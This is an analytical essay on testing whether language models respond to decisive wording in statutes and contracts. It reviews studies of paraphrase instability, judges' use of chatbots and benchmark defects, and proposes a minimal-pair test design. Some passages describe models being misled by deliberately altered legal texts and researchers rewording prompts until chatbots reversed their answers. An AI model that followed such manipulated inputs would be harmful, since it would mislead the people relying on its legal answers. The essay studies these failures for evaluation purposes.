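GPT-5.2 had also rarely found exactly the right articles before the attack. It was right both before and after in 0.82% of cases, and the attacks made 56.25% of its initially correct answers wrong. Its initial accuracy was therefore 0.0082 / (1 − 0.5625), or about 2%. The same calculation for LexGuard gives 31%, but a more detailed table in the paper puts its initial accuracy between 5% and 11%. The published figures are inconsistent, so they are weak evidence about how much the solver improves stability.

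For questions about wording, the test's bigger limitation is that it changes the facts of a case but not the statute. The prompts published for LexGuard's article selection contain the case but not the law, so the model has to rely on what it learned about the Chinese criminal code in training. A high score would show that the model can identify which facts normally matter, but not that it would detect a change in the statute's text, such as "or" replacing "and" in Article 67.

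The plumber's insurer could make the same mistake when testing a claims tool. Changing "the van was locked" to "the van was unlocked" in the claim tests only whether the tool uses the facts. To test whether it also uses the policy's wording, the insurer could change "and" to "or" in the policy.

Some of the edits also change several facts at once. The paper's sample record adds an intermediary, a purpose for the bribe and a surrender, so a changed answer wouldn't show which of the three caused it.

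*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test on Chinese environmental enforcement, includes a task that keeps the facts fixed, changes the legal provision and specifies the expected answer under each version.

### When is it wrong to follow an altered text?

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, did alter the law itself. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union legal act affects another, for example by repealing it. Models answered from memory, then with the genuine texts, and then with altered texts designed to make a wrong option look right. These are the percentages correct under the real law for four of the seven models, where random guessing would score 25%:

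| Model | From memory | Genuine texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

In one question about fishing rules from 1983, a new regulation covered saithe, while herring stayed under an older one. The altered version said that the new regulation applied to "all fishing voyages" and moved the herring provisions elsewhere, so one regulation seemed to govern both fish. Another alteration raised a threshold from 2,800 million to 2,900 million ECU, a forerunner of the euro. At that amount, the European Commission had to inform the Council, where the member states' governments meet.

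Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory but only 14.0% correctly when given the altered texts. It therefore failed with the altered texts on at least 56.5% of the questions despite having answered them correctly from memory. The prompt instructed the models to watch for details that might be incomplete or misleading.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models trust official-looking sources too much, and that larger models are more prone to this. Four of the seven models did worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones, although the paper describes the problem as most acute in law.

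Someone who asks about real EU law and gets an answer based on a false copy has been misled. But a lawyer who asks what a contract says needs the model to follow the text, even if it differs from every similar contract the model has seen. If the insurer changes "or" to "and" in next year's policy and the plumber renews it, the new wording decides her claim. Whether following a text is an error depends on whether that text is legally in force:

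| Text given to the model | Model follows the text | Model follows its memory of the usual or earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| A false copy of a statute | Wrong | Right, if its memory is up to date |
| A statute as validly amended | Right | Wrong |
| A signed contract with an unusual term | Right | Wrong |

A model often can't tell from the wording which of these situations it is in. A threshold of 2,900 million looks the same whether a legislature or a forger wrote it. Whoever supplies the document has to check that it is the version in force, and can then tell the model to treat it that way. The prompt in this experiment didn't specify whether the document was the version in force.

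The low scores with altered texts are therefore also evidence that the models used the texts they were given. The two strongest models in the table scored highest with the genuine texts and lowest with the altered ones, as one would expect if they followed whichever text they received. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether models notice changes to single words, because another model wrote the alterations and was told not to limit itself to small details. The paper also reports no check by a lawyer that the altered text made the wrong option correct.

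Models can also make the opposite error and apply old law after a statute has been amended. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that in LawShift, an earlier test of statutory amendments, models relied on outdated legal concepts from their training instead of applying the new provisions.

Real amendments in Thailand provide more encouraging evidence. In *NitiBench+* (2026), models answered questions from court cases using either the law in force at the time or the current law. On the 428 questions where an amendment had changed the rule, using the current law lowered the average score by 0.45 points, from a typical score of about 5. Across all 759 questions affected by amendments, the average loss was 0.25 points, so the loss must have been close to zero on questions where an amendment had changed only the wording.

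On average, then, the models responded to changes in the rule and not to mere rewording. But even with the correct version of the law, they agreed with the court on only 59.2% of the questions affected by amendments.

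## Do models change their answer when nothing relevant has changed?

Suppose a model correctly rejects a plumber's insurance claim when her policy says "and" and correctly accepts it when the policy says "or". The model may have noticed the different word, but if its answer also changes when she asks "Am I covered?" instead of "Will the insurer pay?", it may have got both right by luck. A program that flipped a coin for every question would get both versions right a quarter of the time. Correct answers to both versions are therefore weak evidence that a model noticed the difference, unless someone has also measured how often its answers change when nothing relevant has changed.

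Consistency also matters for fairness, because the two sides in a dispute rarely ask the same question. A plumber might ask whether her policy covers her tools, while her insurer asks whether it can refuse to pay. If the phrasing determines the answer, each side can show a judge a genuine chatbot reply in its favor.

### Judges who consulted chatbots

Judge Kevin Newsom's trampoline case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), started the debate in American courts. Harvard Law School reports that Newsom first consulted dictionaries but could not tell from them what makes something "landscaping". He and a law clerk then asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means and whether installing an in-ground trampoline qualified. ChatGPT answered yes, as did Google's Bard. The court resolved the case without defining the word, so the replies did not affect the result.

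Newsom was more systematic in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier and left with the money within about a minute. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked three chatbots for the ordinary meaning of that phrase, ten times each. The replies varied in wording but consistently required tangible force, applied by bodily contact or with a device. Pointing a gun probably doesn't meet that definition, yet the court held that the longer sentence applied.

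Newsom found the common core in the replies encouraging. Thirty answers to one question show how much chance affects a chatbot's output, but not what the chatbots would have answered if the question had been worded differently.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes a second American judge who consulted a language model, in 2025. In *Ross v. United States*, the court overturned the animal cruelty conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a car on a hot day. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, had asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car at 98 degrees would harm it, and got a clear yes. When he asked about a German shepherd left outside for five hours at 25 degrees, the answer was roughly "it depends". Deahl used the replies as modest evidence of common knowledge, not of what a word means.

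Judges outside the United States have also used chatbots to interpret law. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite examples from Colombia, India and Pakistan in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*.

### The case for asking, and a chart that changed

*Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2023), which Newsom cited in both opinions, proposes giving a model the contract, and sometimes other evidence, to predict what the parties would have said they meant. Its argument starts from the weaknesses of existing tools. After Hurricane Katrina, a federal appeals court considered whether an insurance exclusion for "flood" applied when human negligence had contributed to the failure of the levees. The court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises before deciding that the exclusion applied, and critics still accused it of favoring insurers.

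Arbel and Hoffman studied the question using embeddings, which represent text as numbers. With ten models, they measured how close the exclusion was to phrases describing various causes of a flood. Natural and man-made causes were mixed together in the results, which they took as support for the court's ruling. They called the method "good enough for many cases" but wanted judges to use it as an aid and to compare several models.

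Grimmelmann and colleagues reran the analysis with the published code, but changed the reference point for measuring distances and the method for putting the ten models' results on one scale.

- Changing the scale weakened the result.
- Changing the reference point made the analysis fail its own quality check, which required absurd causes such as "joy" to come out far away.
- Changing both separated the natural causes from the man-made ones, which reversed the finding.

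The critics object that a judge looking at the chart would not know that anyone had chosen the original settings. They don't say that those settings were unreasonable.

### One prenuptial agreement, several answers

Another of Arbel and Hoffman's examples is closer to how a lawyer would use a model. The Famiglios' prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage up to when either of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. When Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model which filing applied, it gave "second" a 94.72% probability of being the next word in its reply and "first" a 0.68% probability.

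Grimmelmann and colleagues varied things that should not matter:

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, replaced by a later version | "Second" more than 100 times as likely as "first" | "First" more than twice as likely as "second" |
| The model's own sentence, from "the … filing" to "the date of the … filing" | "First" twice as likely | "Second" five times as likely |
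| Order of two answer options, GPT-3.5 | 91% for option A, "first" | 91% for option A, "second" |
| Names of the spouses, GPT-4 Turbo | 18% for "second" when Jennie files | 49% for "second" when Mark files |

The third row is the most damaging, because GPT-3.5 was choosing the letter A whatever it stood for. The fourth row is less damaging, because when GPT-4 Turbo didn't pick the second filing, it usually wrote a few noncommittal sentences instead of picking the first.

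The article reports somewhat better results in a footnote. Of eight versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 that answered the multiple-choice question, two favored the second filing in both orders. One was Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude model tested, with probabilities of 90% and 100%. Preference for option A was therefore common but not universal among these models, even in 2024.

The critics also asked GPT-3.5 Newsom's two trampoline questions and got the opposite answer. They traced part of the difference to chance wording in the model's reply to the first question, since a chatbot's earlier replies become part of the text it continues. If its list of landscaping examples ended with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of yes to no on the trampoline rose by 71.4%. If the reply contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio fell by 29.8%. For a model that would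 otherwise answer yes half the time, the first effect would raise that share to about 63% and the second would lower it to about 41%. A single answer from such a model is weak evidence, and a judge who asks only once won't see how much the answers vary.

When Arbel and Hoffman asked ChatGPT to state its confidence in an insurance example, it generated the text "90%". The 94.72% for the Famiglios is a probability the model calculated for the next word. Neither number directly measures how many English speakers would read the clause that way.

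Waldon and colleagues started with Newsom's two questions and deliberately made subtle changes to the prompts until the chatbots gave the opposite answers. They warn that a judge might use such "prejudiced prompting" without realizing it. Their search shows that these prompts exist for two examples, but not how often an ordinary rewording would change the answer.

### Nine ways to ask about one claim

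*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of this question. It uses 138 short insurance scenarios from an earlier study, in which more than 1,300 people said whether a claim was covered. In one scenario, a policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages a GPS device that was in the car.

Fifteen models answered every scenario in nine forms. The forms kept the policy and the facts the same and changed only the question. The researchers compared the probabilities of the possible first words of a reply, such as "yes" and "no", and took the likelier answer. For each model and scenario, one answer (covered or not covered) won a majority of the nine. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often each form produced the minority answer:

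| Form of the question | Against the majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
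| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Models gave the same answer to all nine forms in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario. Coin flips would have produced about 8 such cases. On average, 6.1 of a model's nine answers matched its majority answer, compared with 5.7 for coin flips.

The models weren't answering at random, though. A model that replied "yes" or "A" to everything would have its answers split five to four on every scenario, because the forms reverse what "yes" and "A" mean. The answers of the smallest instruction-tuned model, a version of Llama, split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. On the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer to every scenario, and Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. Two always chose "covered" and the third always chose "not covered".

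GPT-4, the strongest of the fifteen models, did much better than average. All nine of its answers agreed in only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but at least seven agreed in 125, and the mean was 7.4. When the researchers left out the four question forms that most often produced minority answers, the remaining five answers agreed in 92 scenarios. GPT-4 still gave different answers to five fairly simple questions in the other third of the scenarios, which is a poor result for a tool that a court might rely on.

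Some of the nine forms of the question are hard for people too. People may need a moment to work out whether they disagree that John is not covered, and answering "no" to "Is John not covered?" could mean either that he is covered or that he isn't. The people in the earlier study answered only one straightforward form, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves on the other eight.

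The choice of models also limits what the test can show about current products. Most were base models, which have only learned to predict text, or models with light additional training. The version of GPT-4 was from June 2023, and no model wrote out reasoning before it answered. The researchers chose such models to test whether training on enormous amounts of ordinary text is enough to teach a chatbot how people use words, as Newsom had argued it might be. The results are good evidence that this training is not enough.

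### How closely do the answers match readers?

A model's answers could stay consistent when nothing relevant has changed and still misjudge what words mean to people. On the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answers matched the majority human view in 83% of the scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

The 83% is a little high because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off for the model's answers. They subtracted the probability of "not covered" from that of "covered" and chose the cut-off that best separated the two groups. For GPT-4 it was −0.25, so some scenarios counted as "covered" even though the model gave "not covered" the higher probability. A judge would have no survey for setting the cut-off. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) raises a similar problem with rating scales. When a fact changes, a model's ratings can move in the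 same direction as people's, even though a "4" from the model doesn't mean the same thing as a "4" from a person.

The comparison is also harsh in one way, as the paper's main example of a GPT-4 error shows. In that example, Belinda's home insurance policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favored "covered".

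GPT-4 may have overlooked that paint isn't water, which is the kind of detail a legal reader has to catch. But its prompt told it to consider "just how 'internal source' would be understood", and a bathtub is plainly an internal source. That instruction, which the human participants didn't receive, may have directed the model away from the word "water".

Purushothama and colleagues argue that an error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of such a tool. That depends on how well the alternative performs. Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025) tested models on disputes over ordinary meaning from real cases and found that they predicted laypeople's views about as well as judges had with canons and dictionaries. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. By that comparison, a model might be no worse a guide to ordinary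 meaning than a judge with a dictionary. But a lawyer can try nine prompts and show the court only the most helpful reply.

### Spread and reversals

The best-known test of how rewording affects models' answers is Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). As Purushothama and colleagues describe it, Choi took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's article and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. He found that the relative probability of the two possible answers varied considerably from one paraphrase to another, across several models, training methods and ways of reading the output.

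Arbel and Hoffman reply in *Generative Gap Filling* that Choi measured the wrong thing. Choi reported how widely the probabilities were spread, when a court needs to know how often the verdict changes. The two can come apart:

- If the probability of "covered" ranges from 60% to 95%, the spread is wide, but the plumber wins under every paraphrase.
- If it ranges from 48% to 52%, the spread is tiny, but whether she wins depends on the paraphrase.

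The objection is fair. Another reason for caution is that some of Claude's paraphrases changed the wording substantially. A few may have altered the question itself, in which case a different answer would not be an error.

*Prompting from the bench* largely avoids both problems, because it counts changed verdicts and its nine forms came from people who kept the content as constant as they could. It shows that models of GPT-4's generation and earlier often change their verdicts.

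### Newer models

There is less evidence on models that reason before answering, but it is more favorable. *Sense and Sensitivity*, a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, used new human answers and fewer forms of question. With reasoning on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in wording, but its answers still diverged from people's. If that holds for later models, lawyers should worry less about phrasing and more about whether the answer is right. When researchers repeated the spacecraft scenarios that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed, it gave the same wrong answers every time.

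Reasoning models still give unstable answers to some legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2026), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave commercial reasoning models summaries of whole cases and asked which side should win. The models sometimes changed their answer when given the same prompt again. Deciding who should win a case involves many issues at once, so this doesn't contradict the GPT-5 result on single insurance terms.

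Stable answers can also be slanted. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less, and they appeared to favor governments and corporations. On 19 of the questions, the models' answers differed measurably in one direction from people's, although the difference was extreme on only four. A slant toward companies would hurt the plumber however carefully she phrased her question, and rewording the question would not reveal the slant.

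*Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a deeper version of this risk, because private companies decide how a model is trained and so influence its answers about ordinary usage. They also decide how long a model remains available. OpenAI had withdrawn the model used in the Famiglio example by the time the critics tried to repeat the example.

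### Is there a right answer to test against?

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that reliability would not be enough, because a model might give every lawyer the same answer without that answer being evidence of what a contract means. Similarly, a careful, repeatable survey of breakfast-cereal buyers could establish how hot they believe the sun's surface is, but it would not measure the sun's actual temperature. *Generative Gap Filling* describes the worry as one about verification. Someone can check a model's answer in mathematics, but a disputed contract has no established correct answer to check against.

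The seriousness of the objection depends on the standard of correctness. If the question is what ordinary readers understand, as Newsom's was, a survey provides the correct answers, and the insurance scenarios show that testing models against those answers is practical.

For contracts, Arbel and Hoffman's later experiment with hidden clauses supplies known answers, but only where the hidden clause clearly settles the matter. In *Snell*, the clause was in plain view and the parties disagreed about its meaning, so revealing it would not have resolved the dispute.

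The critics also argue that people accept a judgment because a judge has reasoned from the legal materials to a conclusion, and that a model can produce text that looks like such reasoning without having done it. Better test accuracy would not resolve this objection. But it is an objection to letting a model decide a case, and it has much less force against a lawyer who uses one to find a risky clause. Waldon and colleagues, who oppose asking a chatbot what a term means, still recommend using one to uncover arguments that a judge might have missed.

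Much of this dispute concerns words such as "landscaping", whose meaning reasonable people disagree about. But the question of whether the plumber's locked van is covered under "locked or parked in a garage" has a clear answer. If a model answers it correctly in one phrasing and incorrectly in another, we can tell that it has made a mistake without relying on a theory of interpretation.

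## What test would show that a model responds to the decisive words?

Each experiment described so far supplies part of a good test. *LexFlip* has decisive edits but no harmless ones, Purushothama and colleagues reworded only the question, and Chen, Cai and colleagues edited the facts but not the law. To test whether a model responds to the decisive words, a tester has to make both decisive and harmless edits to the legal text and ask about the same facts each time.

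Each test item contains an original clause, a decisive edit, a harmless edit of the same size, and facts whose legal result depends on the decisive words.

### One complete item

The Maine overtime case is a good model for an item because the court said what one more comma would have done. The real statute is famous, so this item uses an invented law about a different trade:

> An employer must pay overtime for work beyond 40 hours a week. In any week an employer owes no overtime for the cutting, grading, chilling, storing, wrapping for sale or delivery of flowers. If an exemption has two reasonable readings, the one that gives the worker more pay applies.

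Nadia Brandt drives a van for a flower wholesaler. She worked 46 hours last week and spent all of them taking flowers to shops. Does the wholesaler owe her overtime?

| Version | Wording | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "wrapping for sale or delivery of flowers" | Yes |
| Decisive edit | "wrapping for sale, or delivery of flowers" | No |
| Harmless edit | "In any week, an employer owes no overtime" | Yes |

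In the original, "delivery" could be an exempt activity or just a purpose for which someone wraps flowers. The law's last sentence resolves this ambiguity in Brandt's favor. The decisive edit adds one comma, which makes delivery a separate exempt activity, so she loses. The harmless edit also adds one comma, but it only marks a pause.

That last sentence stands in for Maine's rule favoring workers. Without it, the original version would have no certain answer.

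The facts of a case determine whether a change in wording affects the result. If Brandt had spent the week wrapping flowers for sale, she would lose under all three versions. The plumber's "and" and "or" policies give the same result if her van was both locked and in a garage, or neither. They give different results only if exactly one condition was met. Most test items should use facts on which the versions differ, but a few should use facts on which they agree. Those few would show whether a model reverses its answer whenever "and" replaces "or", regardless of whether the change affects the claim.

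The model should see one version at a time, each in a new conversation, and choose "yes", "no" or "unclear" before giving a reason. A person can then check whether the reason mentions the comma. A separate task can show the model two versions side by side and ask whether the difference affects Brandt's pay. This second task measures whether the model judges the difference correctly, and it should be scored separately.

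### Which edits to include

The test needs to include every kind of decisive edit, because a model that handles "not" well may still miss a comma. The first seven rows below cover kinds that have mattered in court. The last two come from *LexFlip*, which groups its edits by legal effect, such as who is bound and how much they owe.

| Kind | Decisive edit | Harmless edit of similar size |
|---|---|---|
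| Punctuation | "sale or delivery" → "sale, or delivery" | "In any week an employer" → "In any week, an employer" |
| Modifier | "phones, laptops and tools kept in a locked van" → "tools kept in a locked van, phones and laptops" | Swap "phones" and "laptops" |
| Connective | "locked or parked in a garage" → "locked and parked in a garage" | "in a garage" → "inside a garage" |
| Duty or permission | "must pay every valid claim" → "may pay every valid claim" | "every valid claim" → "each valid claim" |
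| Article | "a notice stating the date and value" → "notice stating the date and value" | "stating" → "giving" |
| Changed term | "left overnight in a motor vehicle" → "left overnight in a vehicle" | "any tools left overnight" → "tools left overnight" |
| Added or deleted word | "does not cover hired tools" → "does cover hired tools" | "also does not cover" → "does not cover" |
| Party | "the insurer pays the first $200" → "the insured pays the first $200" | "the first $200" → "the initial $200" |
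| Amount or time | "within 30 days" → "within 3 days" | "within 30 days" → "within thirty days" |

Some rows need extra text before they have a definite answer. The modifier row, for example, needs a policy stating that a condition at the end of a list applies to every item. The correct answer for article edits will often remain uncertain, since the Supreme Court split over "a notice".

A harmless edit needs as much legal care as a decisive one. If "van" replaces "vehicle" in only one clause, a court could presume that the new term has a new meaning. Neutral edits taken from other fields can also change legal meaning. The neutral swaps in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) include "said" for "stated", but also "Monday" for "Tuesday" and "two" for "three". In a contract, either of the last two could decide whether someone met a deadline.

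Edits that look weak can also be decisive. Roy Choudhury and colleagues gave their reviewers an example of a change to reject, in which a promise to "comply with all applicable employment laws" becomes a promise to make "reasonable efforts" to comply. They rejected it because the new clause doesn't clearly break any law. But a company that tries to comply and fails has broken the first promise and may have kept the second, so this edit would work well in the test.

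Real amendments include both edits that change the legal result and edits that don't. In an example from *NitiBench+*, Thailand's rule on divorce used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" and now divides it between the spouses, so each still gets half. In another, a bankruptcy provision protected honest buyers from "the two preceding sections", and an amendment replaced those words with "Section 115". The second edit is just as short, but it removed buyers' protection against section 114.

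### Both directions, with and without a hint

The test should make each kind of edit in both directions, for example by changing "or" to "and" in some items and "and" to "or" in others. When a model sees both versions, their order can affect its judgment, as it did for the *LexFlip* judge that reacted more when the text lost a "must" than when it gained one.

A model given one version of a clause at a time has no information about which version came first. Balancing the direction of the edits still matters, for two reasons. If the decisive edit always produced the less usual wording, the test couldn't separate a model that ignores edits from one that always defaults to the usual term. And if the edit always changed the correct answer from "yes" to "no", a model that tends to answer "no" would score well on edited clauses.

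The tester should then run the whole test twice, once as described and once with a hint such as "This clause may differ from the standard wording." The hint has to appear with all three versions, because otherwise it would reveal which ones the tester had edited. A model that does better on decisive edits with the hint probably can use the wording but doesn't do so by default. A lawyer could fix that with a standing instruction, provided the model doesn't also start finding problems in harmless edits. Yang and Wang found a similar trade-off with engineering problems.

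### The two papers behind the design

The design combines two proposals from 2020. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted a method from software engineering that tests a program by changing its input and checking how the output changes. Their CheckList is a grid with language skills, such as negation, in the rows and types of test in the columns. An *invariance* test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, and a *directional* test makes one that should move the output in a known direction.

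The CheckList researchers tried this on programs that rate how positive a text is. One commercial program changed its rating in 20.8% of cases when only a place name changed. When the researchers added a phrase such as "You are lame" to messages sent to airlines, the same program rated 34.6% of them as noticeably more positive. Those programs date from 2019, but the grid is still useful. In a user study, people who had CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

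Directional tests specify only how a model's answer should change when the text changes, so they don't need a correct answer for each text. This makes them easier to create, but they aren't enough for contracts, because an answer can change in the expected direction and still be wrong.

The contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues add a correct answer for each edited text and give credit only when a model gets the whole group right. The researchers advise writing the edits without watching how a model responds, since the test would otherwise target that model's quirks. They estimate that one person can produce roughly 1,000 items in about a week. Legal items will take longer if several lawyers have to answer each one.

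### Four scores

Four scores describe the results, and the last two are new here. *Paired accuracy* is the share of minimal pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. *Net response* is how much more often the model's answers change after decisive edits than after harmless ones.

- sensitivity = (items right on both the original and the decisive version) / (items right on the original)
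- stability = (items with the same answer before and after the harmless edit) / (all items)
- paired accuracy = (items right on both the original and the decisive version) / (all items)
- net response = (share of answers that change after the decisive edit) − (share that change after the harmless edit)

Paired accuracy therefore equals accuracy on the originals multiplied by sensitivity. These scores measure answers, while *LexFlip*'s margin measures how strongly a checker reacts when given both texts.

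Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no items like this:

| | Right on the decisive version | Wrong on the decisive version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 63 | 27 |
| Wrong on the original | 7 | 3 |

The model answered 90 originals and 70 edited clauses correctly, so a vendor could report an accuracy of 160 / 200 = 80%. But its sensitivity is 63 / 90 = 70%, and its paired accuracy is 63%. It changed its answer on 66 items, the 63 it got right both times and the 3 it got wrong both times. If it also changed its answer after 12 of the harmless edits, its stability is 88% and its net response is 66 − 12 = 54 percentage points.

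Pairs matter because a program can get half the clauses right without reading them. Suppose each pair has one clause whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". A program that always says "yes" gets 50% of the clauses right, but it never gets both clauses in a pair right, so its paired accuracy is 0%. A program that flips a coin for each clause also gets 50% of single clauses right on average, and it gets 25% (½ × ½) of the pairs.

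No single score is enough, as this comparison of five imaginary programs shows. Single accuracy covers the original and decisive versions.

| Program | Single accuracy | Sensitivity | Stability | Paired accuracy | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Always gives the wrong answer | 0% | undefined | 100% | 0% | 100 |
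| Reverses a correct answer after any edit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Always gives the right answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |

A model might behave like the fourth program if it recognizes a well-known clause, notices that something is different and assumes that the result must be different too. Only testing with the harmless edit would reveal this mistake, because that edit changes the wording without changing the result.

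A model's total score can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models judged 17 statements about each of 30 contracts, first all together and then one at a time. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose only from 78.63% to 78.82%, but 68 of its 510 answers changed. Of these, 30 went from wrong to right, 29 went from right to wrong, and 9 went from one wrong answer to another. Testers comparing two prompts or two versions of a model should therefore report gains and losses separately.

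### Why the harmless edit has to match

A model can change its answer after a decisive edit simply because any edit can change its output. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily researchers can mistake this effect for sensitivity to the edit's meaning. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

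They argue that no edit changes only one thing. Replacing "or" with "and" changes both a legal condition and the sequence of tokens, and the model may be reacting to either. A harmless edit changes the tokens but not the legal meaning. Net response subtracts the effect of harmless edits from the effect of decisive ones to estimate how much of the response is due to legal meaning. If a model changes 40% of its answers after decisive edits and 38% after harmless ones, there's little reason to think it is responding to the legal meaning of the decisive words.

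The decisive and harmless edits should be about the same size, because larger edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues used paraphrases that altered between 5% and 60% of the tokens in a patient's description. On one question, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the edits grew. If the harmless edits in a legal test rewrote whole sentences while the decisive ones changed a single word, the test would understate the model's net response.

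The test needs paraphrases as a comparison, because asking the same question several times measures only the model's random variation. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edits had a larger effect than that variation, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when measured against paraphrases.

A strict control might also hide real effects. To check that theirs didn't, the researchers swapped the patient's gender again and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models they tested changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. A legal test can include a similar check by asking whether the clause says "and" or "or", because a model that gets this wrong has a more basic problem than misjudging the law.

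Yang and colleagues prefer to compare the probabilities behind the answers, because a count of changed answers misses a fall from 95% to 85%. Their method is sensible for detecting small effects, but Brandt's pay depends on the answer, and some companies don't disclose the probabilities. A legal test should therefore count changed answers first, then use any available probabilities to look for weaknesses that haven't yet caused an error.

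### Setting the answers with several lawyers

A single author shouldn't decide the reference answers. For *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about Bangladeshi law and asked a law graduate and a law master's student to review them. Neither reviewer saw the models' answers or the other's ratings. Both confirmed every reference answer, but each thought two questions needed work, though not the same two.

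It would be safer for reviewers to answer the questions before seeing the key, because a lawyer who sees "no" next to Brandt's question may find an argument for "no" and approve it. Each lawyer should read the three versions in random order, with the full law and facts, and choose "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each.

Even unanimous agreement among a few lawyers can hide a dispute. Suppose a third of lawyers would read a clause the other way, as three of the nine justices did in *Pulsifer*. The chance that a random panel of three lawyers is unanimous is:

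(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 9/27 = 1/3

With five lawyers, it is 33/243, or about one in seven. It also helps to ask whether a competent lawyer could argue for the opposite answer.

Careless mistakes cause the opposite problem by making good items look flawed. If each lawyer makes a mistake on 5% of the texts, three lawyers who each read three versions will all give the intended answers for only about 63% of good items (0.95⁹). Lawyers who disagree should therefore get a chance to correct mistakes, but nobody should press them to agree.

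Items on which the lawyers still disagree belong in a separate set with its own score. The claim for the plumber's phone would go there, and only an answer that covers both readings would get full credit. Without these items, the test could not detect a model that is overconfident about disputed wording, but mixing them with the others would lower a model's score for siding with a reasonable minority.

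### What audits have found

Agreement among lawyers doesn't guarantee a correct key or a working scorer. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined nine public tests that ask models to apply written rules, and found defects of several kinds:

| Defect | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | A tax program left out an instruction to replace a negative amount with zero | 27 of 300 reference answers changed |
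| Broken scorer | A program deleted the decimal point in $259,487.13 and read it as $25,948,713 | Correct scoring raised accepted answers from 8–9 to 87–91 out of 96 |
| Opposite answers to the same question | 60 groups of identical inputs had conflicting labels | A program that treats identical inputs alike must miss at least 61 |
| Missing replies left out | A scorer ignored questions with no usable reply | Counting them as wrong lowered Gemma 4 31B from 58% to 47% |

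The scoring fix in the second row also gave models credit for a correct answer of zero, but most of the gain came from keeping the decimal point. All three models' replies were the same before and after the fix.

One answer key contained the kind of mistake this test is meant to detect. A question asked who could accompany an employee to a meeting "other than a colleague and her trade union representative", but the reference answer included both, so a model that applied the exclusion would have lost credit. The same set of questions also had a similar one without the exclusion, for which listing both was correct.

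Errors can also cancel out. One tax program counted a taxpayer's father twice as a dependent and omitted the taxpayer's own allowance. Each allowance was worth $2,000, so the total of $4,000 was correct. Checking only the total would not reveal the errors, but changing the facts might, for example by removing the father.

When lawyers disagree with a model, the lawyers may have missed something. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested research tools on 1,647 questions about unemployment insurance in the US states. The answer key came from a survey that took government attorneys six months. One tool, STARA, reported 181 provisions that didn't exist according to the survey. The researchers looked up each one and found that 135 did exist. Counting those as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

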